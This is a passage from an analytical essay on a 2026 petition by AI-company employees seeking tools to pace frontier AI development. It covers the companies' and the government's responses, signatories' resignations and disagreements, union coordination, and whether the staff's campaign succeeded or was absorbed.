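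The White House later took smaller steps. In late September it announced a channel through which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The channel with China is closer to what the earlier signatories had asked for, because it is international. Neither step lets anyone control the pace of development.

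Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators that autumn. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law limiting how fast AI systems could improve themselves in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". At the end of the month, Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

Some critics doubted that Anthropic had changed. Just before its share listing in November, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless for racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accused its leaders of privately telling investors that this work gave the company a competitive advantage. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026)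 reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond.

### Where the signatories went next

The signatories do not appear to have published a second joint statement by December or formally split into rival groups. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic six weeks after the petition appeared, while Evan Hubinger stayed. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, which also dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least seven signatories had lost or given up their jobs within three months.

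Some staff have looked for ways to act together again. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* mentions the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, which helps employees who want to stay and organise. The post suggests that unions at rival companies could coordinate where the companies can't. For example, researchers at OpenAI might refuse to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor. If Altman replied that Anthropic would build it first, they could ask Anthropic's union whether its members would refuse too.

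The blog argues that unions face less scrutiny under competition law than companies do when they make such agreements. That may be true of an agreement among workers alone, but if executives used the unions to arrange a slowdown they could not lawfully arrange themselves, a court might well treat it as an agreement between companies. No unions at AI companies appear to have tried this.

### The disagreements the petition left open

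The petition's drafters made it easy to sign. thezvi argues that they said about as much as they could without losing important signatories, partly by asking for tools instead of an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, thought this made the petition too mild. Readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while some signatories meant human extinction.

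The comments that signatories left on the website show how much they disagreed about:

| Question | One signatory's view | Another signatory's view |
|---|---|---|
| Should companies slow down soon? | David Clyde (OpenAI) was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon | Jeremy Hadfield (Anthropic) did not think the current pace was dangerous yet |
| What would slowing down mean? | Micah Carroll (OpenAI) thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban | Grace Atwood (Anthropic) wanted to move effort into safety research without doing less research overall |
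| Should companies wait for governments? | John Schulman (Thinking Machines) wanted them to start designing the tools voluntarily | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic) wanted binding regulation because voluntary promises were not enough |
| How should the United States treat China? | Dylan Moore (OpenAI) wanted America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced | Michael Thiessen (Google) wanted to work with China, which he thought was willing |

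Most signatories left no comment, so the table cannot show how common each view was. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

A pacing agreement would also give somebody a lot of power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed despite fearing that many plans for a slowdown would leave a few people in control of AI. He thought inventing a mechanism during a crisis would make this more likely. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) trusts neither companies nor national governments to decide and proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly. The signatories had asked only for the tools, so they did not have to choose between these arrangements.

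Open-weight models raise another problem because anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot recall them or see who is improving them. An effective agreement on pace might therefore have to limit which models companies publish. Willison describes a letter dated 24 July in which 235 companies and other organisations defended open-weight models. OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban, but wanted a crackdown on companies that copy a rival's model by training on its answers. The two companies could endorse the same petition only because it did not mention open-weight models.

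The petition did not mention military work either. Liguori signed it, although she thought talk of rogue AI distracted people from the harm companies were already doing. Biddle reports that in her resignation letter she called racing to release AI agents "a terrible idea" in present conditions. So she could support a slower pace for her own reasons. But the tools she had requested would not remove any model from a classified military network, and a company could use them faithfully while signing more contracts with the Pentagon.

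### Victory or absorption

The argument that staff won starts with how far the companies moved. In July the signatories asked for the means to slow down in future. By the end of November both companies had admitted outside evaluators, and Anthropic had accepted a delay that gave its competitors at least six weeks to catch up. The companies gave something up by taking these steps. A petition can also change what people feel able to say. Schulman signed partly to make it common knowledge that people at rival companies wanted to coordinate, and Amodei then used the petition's language in the title of his essay.

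The opposite reading is that the companies defused the dissent by agreeing with it. They risked little by supporting a request that only the US government could grant, and their support made it harder to present the petition as a protest against them. OpenAI endorsed pacing in July, then in October dismissed the researcher who had coined the term. The dismissals support this reading only if OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext, which nobody outside the company has established. The lack of a second joint statement fits it better, though the signatories may have been satisfied with what their employers did in September.

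It is hard to tell how much of the later change was due to staff. Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay, faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not mention pressure from employees, though a chief executive might prefer not to. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and was the first to promise evaluators, and OpenAI was second in both. Staff pressure could explain that order, but so could the leaders' existing views, because employees sign more readily when they know their leaders already agree.

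On this evidence the petition was a modest success, because it made executives' support for pacing public and gave staff a promise to hold them to. Google's staff had got their employer to end the Maven contract against its wishes, and Google lost business as a result. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the signatories and the leaders mostly wanted the same thing in July, so nobody has yet seen how either company would respond if its staff and leaders disagreed.

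The evaluators give these promises a safeguard that Google's AI Principles lacked. Google could delete its pledge on its own. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would know immediately and could probably say so. But an evaluator who reports that a company has sped up again cannot make it slow down, and Congress has not passed the law Amodei wants.

The coalition also achieved much more for some members than for others. Signatories who wanted companies to prepare for a slowdown have seen some progress, and those who wanted an immediate slowdown have seen a delay of at least six weeks at one company. Those who care most about military uses have gained nothing from the petition, and they have the least reason to join its supporters in another campaign that is only about the pace of AI development.
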